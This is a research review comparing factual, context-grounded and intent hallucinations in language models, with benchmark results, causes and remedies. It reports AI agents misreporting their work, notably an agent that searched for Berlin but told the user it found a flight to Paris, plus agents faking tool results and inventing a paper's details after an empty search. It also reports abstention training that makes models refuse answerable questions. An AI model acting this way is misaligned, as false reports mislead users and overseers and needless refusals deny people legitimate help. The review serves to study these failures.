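The test of input hallucinations has two sets of 500 prompts. One set contains tasks that need a tool the model doesn't have, such as running code, reading a file or querying a database. The prompts in the other set refer to a missing attachment or contain an unfilled placeholder. Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating on 84.8% of the tool prompts and 93.8% of the prompts with missing context. Earlier models often wrote a fake tool call and result, whereas Mythos Preview tended to state that it lacked the tool and offer an alternative.

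Whether a request has a false premise or a missing attachment, the user has assumed something untrue, and the best reply doesn't do what the request literally describes. The difference is that the model has to know when the landing took place to reject the date 1968, but can notice a missing attachment just by examining the prompt.

Results for older models suggest that rejecting false premises and avoiding hallucination on the tool prompts are separate abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 76.0% of false premises but avoided hallucinating on only 26.0% of the tool prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, rejected fewer false premises (56.7%) but avoided hallucinating on far more of the tool prompts (61.8%). This reversal would not be visible in a single honesty or hallucination score.

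Claude Opus 4.7 had pass rates of 89.5% on the tool prompts and 91.8% on the missing-context prompts, where a higher rate means fewer hallucinations. It did better than Mythos Preview on one set and slightly worse on the other, but with 500 prompts per set, a difference of two percentage points could easily be chance.

These figures come from spring 2026 and may not hold for newer models. Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. It then published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and, according to its *Announcements* page, released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

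The scores are far higher than the 4% to 29% that models from 2024 achieved on FaithQA's tasks with missing input. The two tests are not directly comparable, because a prompt with no attachment is easier to recognise as incomplete than one with two long articles and a gap where the third should be. Like FaithQA, the sets as described contain only incomplete prompts, so they can't detect a model that always claims something is missing. Anthropic's wider audit of Claude's behaviour covers over-refusal and lists "disclaiming tool results" as a fault, which presumably means disowning results that the model received.

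OpenAI ran a comparable test on GPT-5 in 2025. It removed the images from questions about images and checked whether the model answered as if it could see them. A model that does so fails in the same way as one that summarises a missing article.

### Documents that lack the answer, disagree or are wrong

Material can also be present but unsuitable. FaithEval, a benchmark by Ming and colleagues (2025), tests models with documents that don't contain the answer, documents that contradict each other, and documents that contradict common knowledge. In the last case, a model that is faithful to its context follows the document even if it says, to use the example in the paper's subtitle, that "the moon is made of marshmallows".

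The invented Apollo 11 article, which dates the landing to July 1968 instead of 1969, can illustrate all three.

- **Unanswerable:** The user asks how many kilograms of rock the astronauts collected. The article doesn't include the weight, so a faithful model points this out. "About 22 kilograms" is true but unsupported.
- **Inconsistent:** The user attaches a second article with the date July 1969 and asks when the landing took place. A faithful model reports that the articles disagree. If it just answers "July 1969", it is right about the world but conceals the conflict.
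- **Counterfactual:** The user attaches only the original article and asks for the date. By FaithEval's standard, the faithful answer is July 1968, which is false.

Hao and colleagues distinguish FaithQA from FaithEval because FaithQA focuses on whether an answer fits the query rather than the retrieved documents. This distinction is less clear when material is missing. FaithEval's unanswerable questions come with a document that doesn't contain the answer, while in FaithQA's three-article tasks the document itself is missing. In both cases, the model lacks evidence it needs and should tell the user, but failing to do so counts as unfaithfulness to the context in FaithEval and as intent hallucination in FaithQA.

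The labels within FaithQA are also inconsistent. Hao and colleagues write that their results agree with FaithEval's and that models given incomplete or noisy documents often show "omission-style intent hallucination". But they classify the FaithQA tasks with incomplete documents under misinterpretation.

For the counterfactual documents, the correct answer depends on what the user wants to know. A lawyer who asks what a witness statement contains needs its actual contents, including any errors. But a student who attaches a textbook chapter with the wrong date for the Apollo 11 landing and asks when it happened probably wants the real date, so a model that always follows the document would mislead the student.

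### True additions that the source doesn't support

In the title of their paper on summaries, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) called true but unsupported additions "hallucinated but factual". The sentence about Michael Collins staying in orbit is an example, because the Apollo article doesn't mention him.

Whether the addition is also an intent hallucination depends on what the user asked for:

| Request | A summary that adds the sentence about Collins |
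|---|---|
| "Summarise this article using only what it contains." | fails |
| "Summarise this article." | open to dispute |
| "Summarise this article and add one fact it leaves out." | passes |

The sentence is true and unsupported in all three cases. With the last request, a summary that stayed within the article would fail because it would omit half of what the user wanted. A grader who counted every unsupported sentence as a hallucination would mark every correct answer to that request as hallucinated. So checking an answer against the material sometimes requires knowing the request.

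With the plain request, the objection to the addition is that readers expect everything in a summary to come from the source. A reader who learns about Collins from the summary may later cite the article for it. This hardly matters for background on the Moon landing, but in a summary of a contract, a true sentence about the tenant's legal rights could lead the reader to believe, wrongly, that the landlord had agreed to them in writing.

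This is the same kind of false belief that a user gets from a summary of a missing article, and a model can prevent it in the same way. For example, a model could write "The article doesn't mention Michael Collins, who stayed in orbit." This gives the reader the fact without misrepresenting the source, although a strict grader would still mark the fact as unsupported.

### The request decides which source counts

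Users often indicate whether to answer a question from the document or from facts about the world. If an article wrongly dates the Apollo 11 landing to July 1968, that date is still the right answer to "According to this article, when did Apollo 11 land?" But the right answer to "Is it true that Apollo 11 landed in July 1968?" is no, even if the user attaches the article. In both cases, the user has set what Liu and colleagues call the conflict policy, the rule for which source prevails when two disagree.

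A model that answers "July 1969" to the first question gives the correct date, but it answers a question about the world when the user asked about the article. Its answer is both unfaithful to the article and an intent hallucination. Answering "yes" to the second question is faithful to the article, but it is false and doesn't give the user what they wanted.

Many requests don't make clear whether the user wants the answer given in the supplied material or the correct one. Someone who attaches the article and writes "When did Apollo 11 land?" might want either date. A model can cover both readings by answering "The article gives July 1968, but the landing was in July 1969". The first half is true even though the date is wrong, because the model attributes the date to the article instead of asserting it. The article doesn't support the second half, but the answer includes whichever date the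 user wanted.

These dependencies can be written as simple rules. Let *W*, *M* and *R* mean that an answer passes the check against the world, the supplied material and the request. The arrow means "only if", and ¬ means "not":

- "Using only this article, …": *R* → *M*
- "Summarise this article and add one fact it leaves out": *R* → ¬*M*
- "Is it true that …?": *R* → *W*, as long as the answer contains nothing beyond what the user asked

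The last rule needs its condition because a model can answer the question correctly and then add an unrelated falsehood, such as the wrong date for Elcano's return. The first rule can do without one because "only" applies to the whole answer.

Three checks, each with two possible results, give eight combinations. The table shows them for the request "Using only this article, tell me one thing about the Moon landing", with the Apollo article attached.

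| World | Article | Request | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes | passes | passes | "Armstrong stepped out before Aldrin." |
| **fails** | passes | passes | "The lander touched down in July 1968." |
| passes | passes | **fails** | "Armstrong stepped out before Aldrin. They collected rock samples." |
| **fails** | passes | **fails** | "The lander touched down in July 1968. They collected rock samples." |
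| passes | **fails** | **fails** | "The lander touched down in July 1969." |
| **fails** | **fails** | **fails** | "Aldrin stepped out before Armstrong." |
| passes | **fails** | passes | cannot occur |
| **fails** | **fails** | passes | cannot occur |

The last two combinations cannot occur because any unsupported statement breaks the instruction to use only the article. They become possible if the user drops that instruction and writes "Tell me one thing about the Moon landing". "The lander touched down in July 1969" would then pass the check against the request, although it still contradicts the article. "Aldrin stepped out before Armstrong" would also pass if the grader only counted how many things the response gave, but it would fail if the request implies that the thing should be true.

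Of the possible answers to the original request, a model trained on the correct date is probably most likely to give "The lander touched down in July 1969". This is factually correct, but it replaces the journalist's date without telling the user what the article says, so a user checking the article for errors would miss the mistake. The answer with 1968 matches the article but states a false date as fact. The model could fix this by writing "According to the article, the lander touched down in July 1968", which passes all three checks.

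Researchers who run both checks could also count the impossible combinations to estimate how reliable their LLM judges are. If one judge marks an answer as unsupported by the article and another marks it as meeting a request to use only the article, at least one of them is wrong. The judges may have different standards. For example, one might count "Armstrong, an American, stepped out first" as an unsupported addition while the other overlooks the nationality.

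### A search for Berlin reported as a flight to Paris

For agents, the supplied material includes the results of their own actions, so misreading a request early on can lead to a false report later. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces HaluCheck, a benchmark that tests whether models can detect hallucinations in texts and in transcripts of agents at work.

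In this example, the user asks for a flight from London to Paris on May 20. The agent calls a search tool with London as the origin and Berlin as the destination. The tool returns a flight number, BA8472, and a price of 280. The agent then tells the user that it has found flight BA8472 from London to Paris for $280.

Qiu and colleagues label the destination in the tool call as the root error because it violates the user's intent. They label "from London to Paris" in the reply as propagation, meaning it follows from the root error. Their scheme classifies all agent hallucinations, including these two, as faithfulness hallucinations.

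In Hao and colleagues' terms, the tool call is an intent hallucination. Unlike an ordinary answer, it also gives a written record of the requirements the model was acting on at that moment. *C(q)* includes "to Paris", but the call has "to Berlin" instead. The reply mentions Paris again, so the model had not permanently lost the requirement. The record shows which requirement went wrong and when, but not whether the model misread the request or made a slip when filling in the form.

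The reply also contains a context-grounded hallucination. The tool's result doesn't give a destination, so a grader who compared the reply with the result alone would find the route unsupported but not contradicted. Only the tool call shows that the search was for flights to Berlin. If the flight does go there, the reply is also factually wrong.

A grader given only the request and the reply, like the judge in FaithQA, would probably find nothing wrong. Suppose it had four mandatory constraints to check: a flight, from London, to Paris, on May 20. The false reply would appear to meet all four and score 10. An honest reply, "I found flight BA8472 from London to Berlin on May 20", would miss one and score 7.5. The agent would score higher for hiding a mistake that could send the user to the wrong country.

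The term "propagation" slightly understates the agent's second error, because the wrong search didn't force it to report a flight to Paris. It could have noticed the destination in its own call and either searched again or told the user about the mistake. Qiu and colleagues suggest much the same correction. Finding the root error helps a developer see where the process went wrong, but the false report leads the user to buy the ticket.

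The classification also depends on where the first error occurs. If the agent had searched for flights to Paris and then misreported the result as a flight to Berlin, Qiu and colleagues would call it a perception hallucination, in which an agent makes the right tool call but distorts what comes back. The failure would then have begun with the supplied material, whereas in the original example it begins with the request. Both versions give the user a wrong answer, and someone who read only the final message might not be able to tell which had happened.

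The reply contains another unsupported detail, which the worked example leaves unmarked. The tool returned the price without a currency, and the agent added a dollar sign. Leaving this unmarked may be deliberate. In an example that Qiu and colleagues label as free of hallucination, a weather tool returns a temperature of 22 for Tokyo and the agent reports 22°C. Celsius is a safe guess for Tokyo, but dollars are a less obvious guess for a flight from London.

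Another example in the same prompt closely resembles the missing article. A user asks an agent to look up a paper, and the tool reports that it found nothing. The agent still tells the user where the paper was published, who wrote it and what it proposes. Qiu and colleagues give "uncertain" as the correct label. But the agent presented its description as the result of a search that had returned nothing, so the description is unsupported even if every detail turns out to be true. "Uncertain" would make sense if the question were whether the paper exists, because a failed search doesn't prove that it doesn't. A detector that follows this example may label an invented source "uncertain" even when the transcript shows that the agent had no support for it.

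## Do the three failures share causes and remedies?

The evidence is mixed on whether factual hallucination, unfaithfulness to context and intent hallucination share causes and remedies. If all three had the same cause, one remedy might fix them all and the distinction would matter little, but if they arise separately, fixing one may leave the others unchanged or make them worse. Some causes belong mainly to one failure, while others contribute to more than one, including a tendency to answer when the model should stop or ask. Several remedies reduce one failure and increase another. Few experiments measure even two of the failures, though, and none seems to measure all three.

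### Facts the model never learned

Some facts follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays, so a model can't work them out from other facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues study how often a base model, which has learned to imitate a large body of text but has had no further training, gets such facts wrong. They prove a lower limit on its error rate, *err*, that depends on the singleton rate, *sr*, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. With at least 99% probability,

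*err* ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here |*E*| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how poorly the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so with a billion examples the two middle terms come to about one percentage point. If 20% of the examples were one-off birthdays, a well-calibrated base model would give a wrong date at least 19% of the time. One-off facts matter because their number indicates how many other facts the training text leaves out.

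The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for such an answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

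*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2).

The incentive also applies to following instructions. One of the nine benchmarks, IFEval, tests whether models follow instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words. Kalai and colleagues also asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Each guess was a factual hallucination and also failed to follow the condition in the request.

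This argument is theoretical. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different grading rules, so it is unclear how many hallucinations better tests would prevent.

### Memory against the document

When a model contradicts a document in its prompt, the usual explanation is that memorised knowledge overrides the document. A gap in knowledge can't explain this error. Fu (2025), in *SI-FACT*, describes the cause as a preference for internal knowledge over the supplied context. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) cites evidence that a model is more likely to ignore a document the further it departs from what the model has learned.

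Newer models still do this. *Task Matters* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on tasks that required it to rely on a passage. The model scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its knowledge than when there was no conflict. Conflict hurt performance only on tasks that required knowledge, not on those that mainly involved copying from the passage.

Factual and context-grounded hallucinations can have nearly opposite causes. A model that has learned the date of the Moon landing well is less likely to get it wrong without a source, but more likely to give that date even when an article states a different one. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. The experiments change the part of a document that determines the answer and check whether the model's answer also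 changes, which accuracy alone would not show.

Training models to behave acceptably may also contribute. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) attributes some cases where models silently depart from documents to this training. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity in Google's Gemma-3-27B that distinguished documents the model tended to override from matching ones it accepted. Adjusting that pattern raised faithfulness from 76.0% to 93.0%, so the model was often able to follow documents it had overridden. Such fixes may be fragile, however. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports earlier work in which some internal components favoured the document and others favoured the model's memory, but they swapped roles when the conflict between the two changed slightly.

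### Common associations and rare conditions

For omission, the most developed explanation is knowledge overshadowing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, use this name for cases in which a common condition, *A*, crowds out a rarer one, *B*. The model then gives almost the same answers as if *B* were absent:

*P*(*y* | *A*, *B*) ≈ *P*(*y* | *A*)

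Researchers tested OLMo because its training text is public, which let them count how often conditions occurred together. When they asked it for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training text and none of female ones. The count probably missed some mentions of women, since the model also named Fei-Fei Li.

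To test whether imbalance causes the errors, they trained five models on invented facts, with common cases outnumbering rare ones by ratios from 10 to 1 to 100 to 1. They measured the hallucination rate as how often a model gave the common answer to a rare question, relative to how well it had learned the common case. For questions about when an event happened, Llama-2-7B's rate rose from 45.7% to 70.5% as the imbalance grew. Larger models generally did worse. In a separate test with random strings, the rate also rose as the shared part of the prompt got longer relative to the detail that distinguished the rare case. Models might overlook a short condition in a long request in the same way, but random strings are very different from real requests.

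These experiments are better evidence about factual hallucination than about omission, because they mostly test recall of single facts. Only a handful of examples, from OLMo, involve lists that ignore a condition. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), a follow-up, relates the error rate to popularity, length and model size, and also describes the results as factual hallucinations. But Hao and colleagues cite the original work as an explanation of intent hallucination. The same mechanism could produce both, because naming Bengio ignores the user's condition and implies something false about him.

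It also resembles the overriding of documents. If *q* is a question and *d* a document, a model that ignores the document behaves as though

*P*(*y* | *q*, *d*) ≈ *P*(*y* | *q*)

The proposed fixes are similar too. *FaithfulRAG* describes a method that compares the model's probabilities with and without the document, then favours answers that the document makes more likely. Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of comparison to counteract a dominant condition, and report that it lowered hallucination rates by 11.2% to 39.4%. Apparently no one has tested whether one version would reduce both failures.

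### Did GPT-4o overlook the condition?

Hao and colleagues observed that models answering FaithQA's questions favoured famous names even when those names were wrong, and suggested overshadowing as the reason. GPT-4o's choice of Magellan fits this explanation. But GPT-4o also mentioned that he was originally from Portugal, so it may not have overlooked the exclusion of people born there. Alternatively, it may have mentioned Portugal only because short biographies of Magellan usually explain that he was Portuguese but sailed for Spain.

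A gap in knowledge could also have caused the omission. Few people had sailed round the world before the 18th century, and GPT-4o may not have recalled a third who qualified. If so, supplying a list of circumnavigators might have prevented the omission.

Miscounting can also cause more than one of these failures. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The tokeniser splits the name into fragments such as "EEP" and "SEE", which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the name and found one D. Kalai and colleagues attribute the mistake to a poor model of the task rather than a missing fact. A model that miscounts will make a false statement if asked for a count, and break a constraint if asked for a poem with a fixed number of letters in each line.

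Long prompts are another plausible cause of the failures on missing articles, but Hao and colleagues did not compare long and short versions of the same incomplete request.

### Answering instead of stopping

The most plausible shared cause is a tendency to answer whatever the circumstances. It could lead a model to guess a birthday, answer a question that a document leaves open, or summarise a missing article. Preference training may encourage this tendency. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that models learn to give confident answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer answers that agree with them, which might encourage a model to go along with a user who wrongly thinks an article is attached.

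*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) provides some direct evidence that rewards affect hallucination. The researchers collected false claims that models produced during training and later checked whether the models repeated them. Recall rose by 4.83% on average for claims that training had reinforced, compared with 0.17% for claims that received no training signal. Rewarding a hallucination also made the model 7.23% less likely to abstain on it later.

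Partial credit can create a similar incentive for omission, as it does in FaithQA's metric, Constraint Score. Suppose a model answers the request for three explorers with Elcano, van Noort and Drake. The list scores 9.3, because Drake breaks only the optional exclusion of people born in England. If the model leaves him out and admits that it can't think of a third, the score falls to 8.7, because the requirement for three names has a higher weight. Training a model to maximise this score would therefore teach it to pad lists with names that break less heavily weighted constraints.

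*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measures this tendency more broadly, testing 20 models on 20 data sets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some of the questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others lack context or leave the user's intent unclear. In one example, a user states a dog's prescribed dose in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, but doesn't mention its weight.

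Kirichenko and colleagues' results suggest that there is more than one tendency. They tested versions of the model Tülu 3 that its developers published after successive stages of training. Training on example answers and then on preferences improved abstention in most categories, but worsened it for questions that lacked key context. They suspect that the training data contained few such questions. A model can apparently learn to admit that it doesn't know a fact without learning to notice missing context. The tendency also doesn't explain every omission, because a poem with a nine-word line fails even though the user wanted a poem.

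### What each remedy should do

These causes suggest how four common remedies should affect each failure:

| Remedy | Factual | Context-grounded | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving documents | helps if the documents are right | creates new opportunities to misuse a source | helps only if knowledge was lacking |
| Training to abstain | fewer wrong guesses | fewer answers without support | helps with incomplete requests, but adds needless refusals |
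| Longer reasoning | could correct or compound errors | could correct or compound errors | helps with counting, but may distract from simple conditions |
| Checking against the request | helps only if a requirement concerns facts | helps only if the request limits the sources | should help most |

### Documents, and instructions to rely on them

Retrieval can fill a gap in the model's knowledge, but a retrieved document may be irrelevant or wrong. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested models with several kinds of document, first with an ordinary prompt and then with an instruction to answer only from applicable documents and otherwise abstain. The table gives percentages of answers.

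| Document | Answer | Ordinary prompt | Documents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | correct | 98.68 | 91.26 |
| Not applicable | wrong answer that the document suggests | 29.26 | 15.06 |
| Not applicable | correct | 56.84 | 6.99 |
| Not applicable | abstains | 12.17 | 77.85 |

The instruction roughly halved the wrong answers suggested by inapplicable documents. The remaining 15.06% were wrong about the world, lacked a proper source and broke the instruction. With these documents, the instruction also eliminated most of the correct answers, as intended, since those had to come from memory. With correct documents, it had the unintended effect of reducing right answers by seven points, even though the models had the evidence. The instruction changed several requirements at once, so the results don't show which one caused the side effects.

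Telling a model to be faithful can make it less faithful, as happened with five of 15 models in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. Without the instruction, one of these models often restated a document's claim accurately and then added a separate disclaimer. The instruction ruled out the disclaimer by banning any added "knowledge, opinion, or judgment". With the instruction, the model's faithfulness on documents about safety and social topics fell by 26.3 points.

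Training can also make a model rely more on the documents it is given. Fu trained Llama3-8B to prefer faithful answers to unfaithful ones, and its use of the supplied context was 6.2% higher than with the best competing method. That measure doesn't cover other instructions in the request. A model that follows its documents more closely will also repeat more of their mistakes.

### Training to abstain

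*DeclineCraft* (2026) compared models trained to abstain with the original models on 1,000 questions with retrieved documents. For the 3-billion-parameter model, training raised correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%. But the share of answerable questions it answered correctly fell from 49.1% to 22.7%, and it attempted only 43.6% of them. The trained model declined 395 answerable questions, of which the original model had answered 43.2% (about 170) correctly.

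Refusing a question that the model could have answered is a kind of intent failure. The training therefore reduced unsupported answers partly by creating intent failures.

This trade-off may depend on the method. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes an intervention that made reasoning models abstain more often, while their accuracy on answerable questions usually stayed close to its original level. Kirichenko and colleagues also increased abstention by describing in the prompt when a model shouldn't answer. This didn't cause many more needless refusals, but they doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

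### Longer reasoning

Reasoning can make models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention was 24% worse on average. It fell even on mathematics and science questions, which reasoning models are supposed to be good at. When the researchers removed context from some of these questions, the reasoning models often made up the missing information. Giving one of them more room to reason improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

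The models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway, so detecting a problem isn't enough to make a model withhold an answer. The LLM judge was a small model that agreed with human labels 88% of the time, and changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Still, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same weakness when it compared seven reasoning models with their ordinary versions. As the title indicates, rewarding more efficient reasoning improved abstention, so the weakness isn't inevitable. Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury's small models also rejected more invalid requests when they reasoned step by step, although they were also given worked examples.

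The effect on factual hallucination is less certain. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) tested 12 models on three benchmarks and found more hallucinations after large-scale reasoning training. Sometimes the reasoning was correct but the final answer was wrong. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that the result depends on the training method. Training only on example answers or only with reinforcement learning (which rewards correct results) could increase factual errors, whereas combining the two reduced them. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources and found no matched comparison establishing that a specific intervention improved reasoning while making a model less factually reliable.

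Reasoning can also make a model worse at following instructions. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. On IFEval, 13 of 14 models did worse with reasoning, and Llama3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. Every model did worse on ComplexBench, which has more complicated instructions. The drops were often small for stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, fell from 90.6% to 90.2% on IFEval.

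Reasoning helped with formatting and exact wording, such as using a rare letter six times. It hurt when the model focused on content and missed a simple rule, or added a helpful explanation the user had ruled out. Li, Yu and colleagues also found that models' attention to the prompt's constraints fell when they wrote an answer after reasoning. They measured only instruction-following, so their results don't show whether the answers became more accurate or more faithful to a source.

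*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes earlier work that rewarded models for factual precision, detail and relevance together. A reward for precision alone could teach a model to give short, safe answers that are true but don't help the user.

### Checking the answer against the request

Having a model check its draft against each requirement might keep it from ignoring conditions, but the closest test of this had mixed results. Li, Yu and colleagues had models review their reasoning and answers and then revise them. On IFEval, 10 of the 13 models with published results did better this way than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but only seven did better than when they answered without reasoning or review. On ComplexBench, most models did worse with review than with step-by-step reasoning alone.

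Self-checking can fail because the same model that broke the requirement also checks for the mistake, as with the false checklists in Kruthof's experiment.

An outside check is more reliable when a program can apply it, as in *Intent Engine*, where code rejected unsupported requirements. A program can also count the words in a line of poetry, but checking where an explorer was born requires a reliable source of facts.

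## Does each kind need its own benchmark?

Each of the three failures needs its own label, because an answer can avoid any two of them and still have the third. The three don't necessarily need separate sets of questions. Most benchmarks test for only one failure, so their results can't show how often two occur in the same answer.

### What current benchmarks check

Tests of factual hallucination usually consist of short questions with known answers. The model gets no documents, and a grader compares its answer with a reference answer. TruthfulQA, for example, has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

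Tests of context-grounded hallucination give the model source material to work from. RAGTruth contains about 18,000 responses that models wrote from retrieved documents, with labels for whole responses and for individual words. Its errors arose naturally, whereas researchers deliberately inserted errors into many newer data sets.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) covers both factual hallucination and unfaithfulness to context. Its Parametric test consists of short factual questions that models answer from memory, and its Grounding v2 test compares answers with a supplied document. Two other tests involve images and web search. The leaderboard combines the four results into one factuality score, which on its own can't distinguish a model that remembers facts but misreads documents from one with the opposite problem.

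Instruction-following tests compare the answer with the request. IFEval uses requirements that a program can verify, while InfoBench splits each request into parts and checks them separately.

| | Factual | Context-grounded | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer compared with | reference answers or other evidence about the world | the supplied documents | the request |
| Examples | TruthfulQA, FACTS Parametric | RAGTruth, FACTS Grounding v2, FaithEval | IFEval, InfoBench, FaithQA |
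| A fault the check can miss | an accurate answer that is longer than the user wanted | a wrong date copied from the document | a false detail that the user didn't ask for |

Scores from different columns aren't comparable. For example, Claude Mythos Preview scored 60.1% on Anthropic's factual questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval, but this doesn't show that following instructions is easier than recalling facts, because the models differ and Anthropic chose its questions to be hard.

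### What FaithQA adds to instruction-following tests

FaithQA's contribution depends on the task.

| FaithQA task | Closest existing tests | What FaithQA adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fact lists | InfoBench | conditions that require factual knowledge to check, and a separate fact check of failed lists |
| Stories and poems | IFEval, InfoBench | little apart from more requests |
| Judging a response with one input missing | AbstentionBench, Anthropic's missing-context prompts | three inputs, any one of which can be missing |
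| Relating or summarising three articles with one missing | FaithEval | a missing document, instead of a document without the answer |

The fact lists are closer to everyday requests than IFEval's requirements, but they are harder to grade because checking them takes factual knowledge. The fact check of failed lists was a first attempt to measure how often two failures occur together, though its results are hard to interpret.

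The writing tasks add the least, because earlier researchers reported similar trouble with counting letters and words, as Hao and colleagues acknowledge. IFEval's method is also better for those requirements, since a program counts words more reliably than GPT-4o does.

Constraint Score is not a clear improvement on simpler scoring either. If every constraint had the same weight, the score would be the plain share of requirements met:

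10 × (constraints satisfied) / (all constraints)

The explorer list that fails only the exclusion meets five of its six constraints, so it would score 8.3 instead of 9.3, which would make the omission easier to see.

FaithQA's most useful addition is its tasks with missing input. Standard instruction-following tests supply everything the model needs, so they can't show whether it would notice that something was missing. AbstentionBench and Anthropic's tests now measure similar behavior in newer models, but FaithQA's long prompts are still unusual.

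### The same answers under two criteria

The best evidence for separate labels comes from *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026). They studied benchmarks in which a grader compares a model's answer with a short reference answer and marks it as hallucinated or not. The grader can apply either of two criteria, and benchmark designers often don't specify which.

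Let *a* be the model's answer, *R* the set of reference answers, and claims(*a*) the factual claims in the answer. *R* ⊨ *c* means that the reference gives enough evidence for claim *c*, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* means that it contradicts *c*. The symbol **1**[…] equals 1, meaning a hallucination, if the condition in the brackets holds, and 0 otherwise. Under reference faithfulness, one unsupported claim is enough:

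*y*<sub>faith</sub>(*a*, *R*) = **1**[∃ *c* ∈ claims(*a*) : *R* ⊭ *c*]

Under factual correctness, a claim must contradict the reference or be false:

*y*<sub>fact</sub>(*a*, *R*) = **1**[∃ *c* ∈ claims(*a*) : *R* ⊨ ¬*c* ∨ (verifiable(*c*) ∧ ¬true(*c*))]

Here ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". A claim is verifiable if it gives a specific detail, such as a name or date, and true if the annotators judged it correct.

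Suppose the question is "Who was the first person to step onto the Moon?" and the reference answer is "Neil Armstrong". The table shows how each criterion would treat five invented answers:

| Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| "Neil Armstrong." | passes | passes |
| "Neil Armstrong, in July 1969." | **fails** | passes |
| "Neil Armstrong, in July 1968." | **fails** | **fails** |
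| "Buzz Aldrin." | **fails** | **fails** |
| "I'm not sure." | passes | passes |

The criteria give different results only for the correct answer with a true addition. "I'm not sure" passes both because it makes no claim about the Moon, although it doesn't answer the user's question. The annotators' instructions likewise excluded vague and incomplete answers from the hallucination label. Neither criterion would detect an omission, so a benchmark that covers all three failures needs a third label.

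The factual criterion also depends on the reference being correct. If a reference gave the landing date as July 1968, an answer with the correct year would contradict it and count as a hallucination.

To find out how much the choice of criterion matters, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three data sets, including TruthfulQA, and had Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B answer each one. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, using outside sources where the reference wasn't enough. A second person independently labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 271, or 90.3%. Cohen's kappa was 0.808, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

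Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference doesn't support, and included an instruction not to use outside knowledge. The factual prompt defined it as a contradiction or a false specific detail, and included a note that information missing from the reference may still be true. The table shows each judge's kappa with the first human annotator under each prompt.

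| Judge | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 → 0.779 | 0.240 → 0.766 | 0.021 → 0.619 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 → 0.756 | 0.498 → 0.770 | 0.194 → 0.626 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 → 0.764 | 0.740 → 0.764 | 0.693 → 0.706 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 → 0.303 | 0.227 → 0.470 | 0.278 → 0.218 |

The choice of prompt could greatly change published hallucination rates. The error counts imply that GPT-5.4 marked 297 of Mistral's 300 answers (99%) as hallucinated with the faithfulness prompt and 176 (59%) with the factual prompt. The human annotator marked 153 (51%).

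The extra verdicts that Valjakka and colleagues call false positives are errors only by the factual criterion. GPT-5.4 may have followed the faithfulness prompt literally. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human annotator under both prompts, which could mean that it ignored part of the faithfulness prompt. Nobody labelled the answers for faithfulness by hand, so the results don't show which judge followed that prompt better. As the researchers note, faithfulness is often the right criterion when a model has to work from supplied documents.

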